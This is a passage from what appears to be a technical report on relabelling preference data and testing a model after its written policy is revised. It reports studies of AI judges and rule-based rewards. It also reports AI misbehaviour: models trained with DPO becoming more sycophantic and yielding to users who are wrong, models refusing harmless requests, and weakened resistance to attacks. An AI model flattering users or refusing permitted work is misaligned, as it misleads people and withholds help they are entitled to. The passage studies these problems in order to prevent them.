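The method is most useful when the revised policy requires more or less of something the model has already learned. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues made a small reasoning model use 54.6% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy on mathematics. They did this by strengthening a change that another team had already trained into a version of the same model, which took a small fraction of the original compute. The method can't add a rule that the original training didn't cover. If the original training also made the model more cautious about medical advice, a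 higher λ would strengthen that caution too.

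## Producing preference labels from the written policy

If neither the old labels nor the old model reflects a rule, adjusting them cannot teach it, and the developer needs new labels. An AI judge can produce these from the written policy. When the policy changes, the developer edits the judge's instructions and reruns the judge. How well this works depends on how precisely the instructions describe the desired behaviour and on which responses the judge tends to choose when the instructions don't settle the matter.

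### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without using any human labels about harm. Their written policy, which they called a constitution, was a short list of principles in plain English.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harm, criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first named an app, then rewrote its answer to advise against it as an invasion of privacy. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about which better fitted one of 16 principles. This gave 182,831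 comparisons about harm. The team added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, more than two-fifths of the total, then trained one reward model on both sets and ran reinforcement learning.

The judge's labels were probabilities, and the reward model learned much better from them than from all-or-nothing choices. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. A developer could soften the labels for DPO in the same way, as DP3O does with a reward model's estimates.

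Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm, but this was not a clean test of AI labels against human ones. Anthropic had collected the human labels under earlier instructions, which probably rewarded evasive answers. By the time of the test, it was telling crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human labels were therefore out of date, much as they would be after a policy revision. The result is better evidence for the value of fast relabelling than for the judge's accuracy.

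Bai and colleagues wanted to be able to change the training objective without collecting new human labels. They soon had reason to, because models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only informally.

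This approach is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that it performed about as well as human feedback on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. RLAIF improved on a supervised model even when the judge was the same size as the model being trained, or the same checkpoint. Having the judge score responses directly, without a reward model, worked better still. But helpfulness and harmlessness are much simpler standards than a written policy with dozens of specific rules.

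### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues wanted a judge that could apply rules as detailed as an annotator's instructions. They had noticed that language models are more accurate when answering one narrow question than when rating a response against a whole policy, so they split their policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".

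The policy first assigns each kind of request a type of response. The model should give a hard refusal to a request for criminal advice, which means a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give a soft refusal to someone who expresses a wish to harm themselves, acknowledging how they feel. It should comply with safe requests, including ones that merely touch on a dangerous subject. Ranking rules then sort responses into classes according to which propositions are true. A simplified version for two of the types looks like this:

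| Class | Request the model should refuse | Request it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Complies and is helpful |
| Less good | Refuses but judges the user | Complies but is unhelpful |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Does not comply |

A language model acts as the grader. It reads the relevant definitions and a few examples, then answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses its probability of answering yes. During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a response c to a prompt p is

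$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each $w_i$ is a weight. There are between 18 and 23 of these features, depending on the type of response.

Suppose an outdated reward model scores the refusal in the anxiety example 1.5 and the supportive answer 0.5, while the new rules require support. The grader gives the supportive answer a probability of 0.9 for "complies" and 0.1 for "refuses", and these probabilities are reversed for the refusal. With weights of 1.5 for complying and −1.5 for refusing, the rules add 1.2 to the supportive answer's score and subtract 1.2 from the refusal's. The supportive answer now scores higher, with a total of 1.7 against 0.3 for the refusal.

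To find the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one response containing the forbidden material. Automatic checks confirmed that each response had the intended traits. The developers therefore knew the correct ranking without asking anyone for labels. For a response a that should rank above b, the loss is

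$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\right)$$

In the example, adding the rules reduces the loss from 2 to 0, because the gap becomes 1.4, which exceeds the required 1. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

People labelled only 518 responses, marking which propositions were true of each, and the team used these labels to refine the grader's prompts. If a revision only changes which traits are desirable, the developer can rewrite the ranking rules and refit the weights. A new requirement, such as first asking whether the user is in immediate danger, needs a new proposition and some hand-labelled examples to test it.

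The grader has to be a capable model. On the hand-labelled responses, average accuracy rose steeply with size:

| Grader | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |

The largest grader was about the size of GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 should do better. Even so, errors are more likely when a rule combines several propositions. If a ranking depends on six propositions and the errors are independent, a grader that is 93.6% accurate on each gets all six right 67% of the time, although many of its mistakes would not change the ranking.

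Mu and colleagues then compared a model trained only on helpfulness data, one trained on human safety labels as well, and one that used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model produced them. F1 here combines the other two columns.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
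| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with the rules leads the helpfulness-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The lead was much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real users. An automatic check found no disallowed content in 96.0% of responses from the model trained with the rules, 69.3% from the model without any safety training, and 99.8% from the human-labelled model. The human-labelled model's F1 score is lower only because it refuses more safe requests, so a developer who cares far more about preventing harm than about unnecessary refusals might still choose human labels.

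In a smaller test, the most relevant one for revisions, the team took a reward model trained on outdated safety data and added the rules to its scores without relabelling anything. F1 rose from 87.7% to 94.2%. However, the automatic evaluation used the same propositions as training, so it would have missed some of the grader's mistakes.

The method also requires the developer to already have human demonstrations and comparisons for helpfulness, a moderation model that can find relevant prompts, and the means to run reinforcement learning.

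### Using the same grader to make DPO pairs

Mu and colleagues did not try their grader with DPO, but it could produce pairs as follows:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The grader checks the propositions, and the ranking rules sort the responses into classes.
3. The developer takes an ideal response as the preferred one and a response from a lower class as the dispreferred one. If several are ideal, a reward model for helpfulness chooses between them.
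4. If none is ideal, a language model writes one with the written policy in its prompt, and the grader checks that response too.

The preferred response must be ideal, so this procedure does not create pairs in which both responses break the rules. Such pairs make old data harder to sort.

Mu and colleagues would probably object to converting a written policy into preference labels, since they put rules directly into the reward to avoid losing information. For example, their first model trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set, although those labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as marked as bad. The team repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50. DPO pairs could be just as unbalanced, so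 a developer should count how often refusals appear among the preferred and rejected responses. An AI judge can fill a gap in a few hours of computing, without another round of annotation.

The four-response sets that Mu and colleagues used to fit the weights could also serve as DPO data, but reusing them carries another risk. When the model should refuse a request, two of the three pairs containing the perfect refusal would compare it with another refusal. Razin and colleagues found that training mostly on such pairs made models refuse less, so a developer should rely mainly on pairs in which the dispreferred response complies.

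### Rubrics and other ways to apply the text

Rule-based rewards apply the same propositions to every request of a given type. Rubric rewards give each prompt its own checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, its reward is

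$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

A rubric for the anxiety prompt might include a practical suggestion (essential), advice to see a professional if the anxiety persists (important), a helpline for a crisis (optional) and no diagnosis (giving one is a mistake to avoid). The weights add up to 2.9. The supportive answer meets all four criteria and scores 1. The refusal meets two and scores 1.6/2.9, or 0.55. If a revision adds an essential question about immediate danger, the scores fall to 0.74 and 0.41. The supportive answer still ranks higher, but the rubric shows that both answers lack the essential question, which a comparison alone would not reveal.

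The team used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table gives scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no checklist | 23.9% |
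| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics matched human ones only when the model writing them could see a good reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, so pasting a general policy into a judge model's prompt may not be enough. After a policy revision, the developer can have a model rewrite the rubrics, but also needs to check the reference answers because they may follow the old rules.

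Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can also supplement verifiable answers. It cites work in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also be used without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions earlier work that used them to build preference data offline for models that handle images.

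A judge can also take the current rules as input, as Jiang and colleagues' configurable reward model does. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains the model to recall and apply the rules itself. A model first answers prompts with the relevant safety specification in the prompt and reasons about it explicitly. A judge that also has the specification selects good examples, and OpenAI then trains the model on them with the specification removed from the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge supplying the reward. A revision still requires retraining, because the model's weights encode the old rules, but people don't have to write new answers or labels.

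### Pairs made without a judge

Some developers label pairs by which model wrote each response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) always labeled a larger model's response as preferred over that of a smaller model from the same family. They argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better than both.

In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. DPO had taught the model to write more headings without indicating how many were enough.

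The main experiment used about 265,000 prompts to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was always labeled as better than the response from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which had responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs.

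The rule does not work for every pair of models. Training on pairs that preferred a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the preferred responses added little once the model producing them was about as good as the model being trained, whereas Pan and colleagues found that the preferred response mattered most. Both findings could be right if the weaker responses in Pan and colleagues' data were below the level of the model they trained, but neither team tested this.

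*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a larger trial on the 7-billion-parameter version of this open model. The developers compared preference pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 with pairs made up of one response from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1's choices among mostly strong models | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1's choices, with weak models added and the worst response dispreferred | 57.4 |
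| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

The first set of judged pairs did no better than older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good and so differed little in quality. A developer who uses an AI judge after a policy revision may face the same problem and need to add some deliberately poor responses.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairs of this kind. Judged responses from many models raised a small OLMo model's average score by 4.8 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. They blame habits that have nothing to do with quality. If a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses have some trait and a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's do, then choosing by that trait alone, and guessing when it doesn't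 separate the two, picks the preferred response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left| p_c - p_r \right|$$

If the labels always favor the larger model's response, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a model can get 75% of the labels right just by preferring bullet points. More data from the same two models will not help. In one dataset, the larger model's response was longer 82% of the time, while in the judged data the preferred response was longer 55% of the time. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the two sets of mathematics answers.

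Three of the four models they trained improved when the responses came from nine models, still without a judge, but the results stayed well below those with judged data. It is still unclear why Geng and colleagues did so well with a single pair. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different models.

A more worrying result is that DPO can make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models questions and had a simulated user object to their correct answers. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% after training only on the pairs labelled by model size, and 0.6% when those labels were reversed. Qwen3 32B gives in to users about 22 times as often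 as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model learned this difference.

None of the preference pairs openly showed sycophancy. Only 4% involved more than one turn of conversation, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. A judge that checked every response against a rule forbidding sycophancy would probably have passed them all. The GPT-judged half of the data produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, perhaps because the preferred responses in that half came from many models.

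Labels based on model size don't depend on the written policy, which is a weakness when the policy is revised. The larger model may even follow the policy less well. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safety training fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, compared with 79.1% for the original Tülu 3 data, probably because the larger model, Qwen with 3 billion parameters, is easier to attack than the smaller one. A developer could create a more relevant contrast by having one model answer each prompt twice, once with the new policy in its instructions and once with the old one. The two responses would be similar in most ways, and a grader could check that they differ on the rule that changed.

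*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes another way to remove the separate judge. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them under written criteria, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The improved model then writes and judges the next set. Lee and colleagues' success with a judge identical to the starting model suggests that a first round can work. But if the model misinterprets a rule, its labels train the same error into the next model, which judges the next round. This is a particular risk just after a revision, when the model has been trained only on the old rules. A developer should at least put the new text in the scoring prompt and have an independent judge check some of the labels.

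### Objections to AI labels

Some rules are too vague for a judge to apply consistently. Mu and colleagues concede that their method suits behaviour that can be broken down into clear statements, and that it would be hard to write such statements for a good essay. They suggest using rules for what is easy to state, such as a ban on slang, and human comparisons for the rest. Vague instructions also cause trouble with human annotators, such as those who favoured a US suicide hotline. A developer can find vagueness more cheaply with a judge, by having it label the same responses under two readings of a rule and checking where the labels differ.

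Judges also have biases, which end up in the labels. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their pairs with GPT-4o, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for *Olmo 3*, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer. The developers removed conversational pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, accepting lower mathematics scores after DPO in return for more concise answers. The more concise model then did better after reinforcement learning. Curci and colleagues cite research showing that formatting also sways judges, as does similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response. Some judges favour whichever response comes first, which a developer can detect by swapping the order.

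Narrow propositions leave less room for these tastes than a general question about which response is better, but they don't remove the problem, because something still has to choose between two responses that both comply. Blank and colleagues' results also show that a model can learn a trait from the data as a whole, even if no check of individual pairs would find it.

A model judge that misreads a rule can spoil every label on the subject, whereas an annotator who misreads it spoils only their own labels. But shared instructions can mislead a whole team of annotators in the same way, as happened with OpenAI's model that refused everything. Mu and colleagues point out that a correction to a judge's prompt applies to all the data at once, while a correction to annotators' instructions may mean discarding labels and collecting them again. A judge's mistakes are therefore clearly faster to fix,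 as long as someone notices them.

### Work that people still do

People have to write the policy and settle the cases it leaves open. They also need to turn each changed rule into a question a judge can answer, and test the judge on examples they have labelled themselves. A test of 100 labelled responses is enough to reveal a serious misreading, because a judge that gets 94 right has a true accuracy within roughly 5 points of 94%. Examples close to the boundary of the rule are the most useful, because a judge can score well on obvious cases and still apply the rule wrongly.

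Helpfulness training has relied more on human labels than safety training has. Bai and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both replaced human labels only for safety and kept existing human comparisons for the rest. Developers can reuse those comparisons when they revise safety rules, but may not be able to when they change what counts as a helpful answer. Reference answers made a clear difference to the medical rubrics, and in specialised fields experts may need to supply or update them.

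Someone also has to test the trained model in situations the labels barely covered. Blank and colleagues found the sycophancy in Olmo 3 by telling the model that its correct answers were wrong, which rarely happened in its preference data.

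## Checking the model after a revision

A revision is finished when the model follows the new written policy and has not become worse elsewhere. The developer has to test the revised model's responses, because a low training loss does not show that either condition is met.

### What to test

| Check | Prompts | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new written policy | Fresh prompts on the subjects that changed | Responses that still follow the old rule |
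| Behaviour the revision should have left alone | Prompts on other subjects that the old model handled correctly | Responses that no longer comply |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones | More refusals than before |
| General ability | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following | A fall on any one test |
| Resistance to attack | Disguised requests for forbidden content | More successful attacks |

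The first check can overstate how well the revision worked. Suppose the old model already complied with the new rules on 800 of 1,000 fresh prompts, and the revised model complies on 900. It may have kept all 800 and fixed only half of the other 200. In a study of content moderation, *Alignment Inertia* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only in "divergence zones", where the model's existing behaviour and the new rules disagree. A single response may not reflect what the old model usually does, so it is safer to sample several per prompt before deciding which prompts belong in these zones.

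For the second check, a developer can borrow from *VEPA* (2026), a method for updating the formal rules that restrict AI agents. It separately archives cases the previous rules handled wrongly and cases they handled correctly, then counts how many failures each proposed update fixes and how many correct cases it breaks. A developer who uses such archives to choose between candidate models needs other cases for the final test.

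Evaluations should report results for the old and new rules separately. *BabelSafe* (2026) does this for a guard model, which flags unsafe text, after one update to its rules. F1 on users' requests was 0.97 for both sets of rules, and F1 on responses was 0.66 for the old rules and 0.67 for the new. The update did no visible harm, but the guard missed about half of the unsafe responses under both sets, so similar scores before and after an update are not enough to pass a model.

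For general ability, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the average benchmark score before preference training minus the average afterwards. An average can make it hard to see a loss on one test, such as the drop in everyday reasoning after TRACE training.

Tests that use single questions also miss some problems. *PolicyAlign* tested its method only on single-turn text, which would not reveal sycophancy like Olmo 3's. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) criticises developers for calling a model aligned based on benchmarks that differ from its actual use. The checks should therefore include whole conversations that use the product's real instructions.

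### How many cases people need to label

If a share p of n randomly chosen cases passes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 human-labelled cases and 90% agreement, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. With 100 cases the margin is 5.9 points, and with 2,000 it is 1.3. Five hundred cases is a reasonable minimum for one overall figure, but if they cover five changed rules equally, each rule has only 100. An important rule therefore needs several hundred cases of its own.

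Comparing the old and new models takes fewer labels if both answer the same prompts. Suppose that on 500 prompts, the revised model fails 30 that the old one passed and passes 15 that the old one failed. The net loss is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6, so it is probably real. If each model had answered a different set of 500 prompts, the margin of error would be about 3.7 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

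Detecting rare failures requires larger test sets. If none of 500 responses contains forbidden material, the true rate could still be about 0.6% (3 divided by the number of responses). For a product with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 6,000 failures daily.

These margins also assume that the labels are right. If labellers misjudge 5% of cases in each direction, a model with a true agreement of 90% will score 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% on average. Labelling more cases would narrow the margin but would not correct this error. Adding a second labeller and discussing the cases where the two disagree would help more.

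### Why the labelling judge needs an independent check

Suppose a new rule requires the model to ask people with severe anxiety whether they are in immediate danger, and the AI judge counts "I hope you're safe" as asking. The judge rewards that sentence in the training labels, and the model learns to write it. If the same judge then runs the test, the model passes. A person would notice the mistake after reading a few responses.

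A subtler problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then used GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as judges to compare the trained models.

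The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, or 20% of the average. If the same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, the score, which averages the two results, is 20%. A student that is just better would win under both teachers and would not produce this pattern.

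The table shows the average scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on two benchmarks.

| Relation between the judge and the model that supplied the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage does not affect every pair of judges. Leakage also depends on what the judge contributed. The 23.6% score came from supervised training on the teacher's own answers. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between two sampled responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO. A developer who uses an AI judge only for labels therefore risks less leakage than one who also has it write the preferred responses.

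Leakage seems to occur largely through style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so asking them whether they see a resemblance is not a useful safeguard.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a related bias without any training on the judge's data. Judges from four open-weight families compared responses from smaller models in the same families, and no judge saw its own output. On average, a response got 6.7 points more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

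To measure this, a developer has to compare how different judges rate the same family's responses. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's responses were better. The corrected bias was 7.6 points for both.

The order of the responses mattered even more. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the two responses were swapped. Random guessing would give 50%, so position often determined the judges' choice. These were older, compressed models, so newer judges may be more consistent.

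A sensible test uses a judge from an unrelated model family and has people label a sample of the same cases. Their labels can also be used to correct the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues found that an adjustment based on a held-out set reduced GPT-4's bias towards its student models from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's prompt did not help.

### Misbehaviour on neighbouring subjects

Training examples that are correct in one setting can teach a model to behave badly in others. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on appropriate answers, such as advising researchers to preserve and share their data. They then asked the models about settings where the same advice would be harmful, such as an app handling its users' personal data.

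The share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. Training on sex-based selection in animal breeding had a larger effect, raising the share of misaligned answers about gender equality among people from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Screening the training data would not have prevented this, because every example was acceptable in its own context.

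The problem barely appeared in general tests. The rate never exceeded 6.2% on three broader sets of questions, including the safe half of XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding correct examples from the affected subject did.

Bakman and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and wrote their data to provoke the effect, so a typical DPO revision may cause less of it. However, they also found it with an existing instruction dataset. For each changed rule, a developer should write test prompts that resemble the training prompts but call for different behaviour. After a revision that encourages breathing exercises for anxiety, these might come from a user who has chest pain or one who has suddenly stopped taking a sedative.

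### Damage from repeated training

Each round of training can also weaken what the model learned in earlier rounds, according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026). Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

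| First objective, then second | Dataset | Accuracy on the first objective after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | Anthropic's data | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful, harmless | Anthropic's data | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity, coherence | HelpSteer2 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, verbosity | HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless, helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.6% | 95.9% |
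| Helpful, harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Instruction-following, honesty | UltraFeedback | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honesty, instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 82.4% | 84.1% |

In five of the eight training sequences, the model lost some, but not all, of its accuracy on the first objective. Compatible objectives reinforced each other, and a strong safety signal survived later training on helpfulness. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin on helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by ten points. Large gains on some pairs hid losses on others, so a developer should count how many cases got worse as well as average the scores.

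The losses would have been hard to predict because the gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles in every sequence. The second stage did not directly oppose the first, so checking whether new pairs oppose the old behaviour before training on them would have given no warning.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher case by training safe models to give unsafe answers and then training them to be safe again. In the worst result, Llama 3.1's average score on four tests of general ability fell from 77.52 to 55.78 during the repair. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples from Anthropic's data caused this drop, rather than DPO. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model.

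The researchers attribute the fall in scores to poorer instruction-following. In an earlier LoRA run, more than a fifth of Llama's answers on a reading test were not in the required format, and the scoring program marked them wrong. Some of the lost points may come from formatting errors rather than gaps in knowledge. Rescoring the answers by hand would separate the two, but formatting errors still matter because they affect users too. DPO restored safety best overall, but it lowered Llama's general ability, while Gemma 2's stayed fairly stable.

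They also alternated between unsafe and safe training for five rounds with ORPO. General ability declined only modestly, but each kind of training gradually became less effective. The best repair they tried was swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses in the original 390 examples, but it did not return the model to its starting point. A developer who withdraws a revision should therefore restore the weights saved before it, because training on the reversed labels may leave traces of the abandoned rule.

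### How many revisions researchers have tested

Continual preference learning tries to teach a model new preferences without losing earlier ones. The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method, CPPO, which adjusts the weight of each sample in PPO to balance learning against retention. The first version of another method, *COPR* (2023), mixes 1% of earlier data into each new task and keeps the model close to an estimate of the best behaviour on past tasks. *COPR* (2024) reports tests with different task orders and amounts of stored data. The task sequences were short, since CPPO split one dataset in two and COPR used three datasets.

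*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the sequence to six tasks, which appears to be the longest published test of this kind. The tasks cover general conversation, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose answers an AI judge scored out of 100.

| Method | Average change on earlier tasks by the end | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
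| Six tasks in turn, no protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 46.1 |
| Replaying some old pairs | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks together | – | 57.0 |

LifeAlign also replays old pairs, and multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − σ(r))², where r is the margin. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.014 at a margin of 2, so pairs the model already orders correctly have little influence. After each task, LifeAlign also shrinks the part of the weight change that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks. Its lead over simple replay was much smaller on Mistral, where the final scores were 60.1 for LifeAlign and 59.4 for replay.

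Neither step suits a revision that overturns an old rule. A replayed pair with an outdated label would regain influence as soon as the model learned the new rule, because the factor is 0.91 at a margin of −3. Shrinking the overlap with earlier changes might also hold back the change the developer wants. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes continual alignment as fitting current preferences while preserving "historically validated" behaviour, but some of that behaviour is no longer valid after a policy revision. A developer who measures forgetting should leave out cases that the new rules decide differently.

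The six tasks also differ from policy revisions because each brought a new dataset and none rewrote the rules behind an earlier one. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested single policy changes, and *PolicyAlign* leaves policy versions and continual alignment to future research. Meta's social chatbot went through 15 versions, but its guidelines hardly changed. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model follows one written policy through a long series of amendments.

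The last row of the table suggests a simpler approach for developers who still have their old data. They can correct the labels that a revision changed and retrain on the whole collection from the same supervised model, so damage does not build up across revisions.

### Mixed guidelines and changing annotators

The human labels in a test set can go out of date just as training labels do. Suppose 150 of 500 test cases were labeled before the revision, and the new rules would reverse 30 of those labels. A model that followed the new rules perfectly would score 94%, and one that still followed the old rules would be marked correct on those 30 cases.

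Such mixtures arise even in small projects. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial results, made three key updates to its guideline after annotation was finished. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset about prion disease, early annotators did not mark "died" as a complication, but under the final guideline they should.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates that clarify a guideline from modifications that contradict it, and advises putting the effective date on every version. A modification is expected to make old labels wrong, but a clarification can too if some annotators had read the unclear rule differently.

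The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) advises correcting all earlier labels after a late change. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) offers a cheaper method, in which annotators record the guideline behind each label. For example, if a label that favours a refusal cites the rule on mental health, the developer knows to have it reviewed when that rule changes. The record cannot identify old cases that a completely new rule covers, so the developer still has to search for those.

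Labels can drift while the document stays the same. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) notes that this happens naturally as team members change. Putting the same 50 cases into every batch would reveal the drift, because their labels should stay the same until a relevant rule changes.

Individuals also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and participants changed their answers to them about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers had error rates 5% to 16% higher than models trained on stable participants' answers, and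 their errors grew over time.

These participants had no written policy to apply, so trained annotators with a clear rule should be more consistent. But if a labeller gives their usual answer to a case only 90% of the time, even a model that always gives that answer will agree with the recorded labels only 90% of the time, and a target of 95% would be out of reach.

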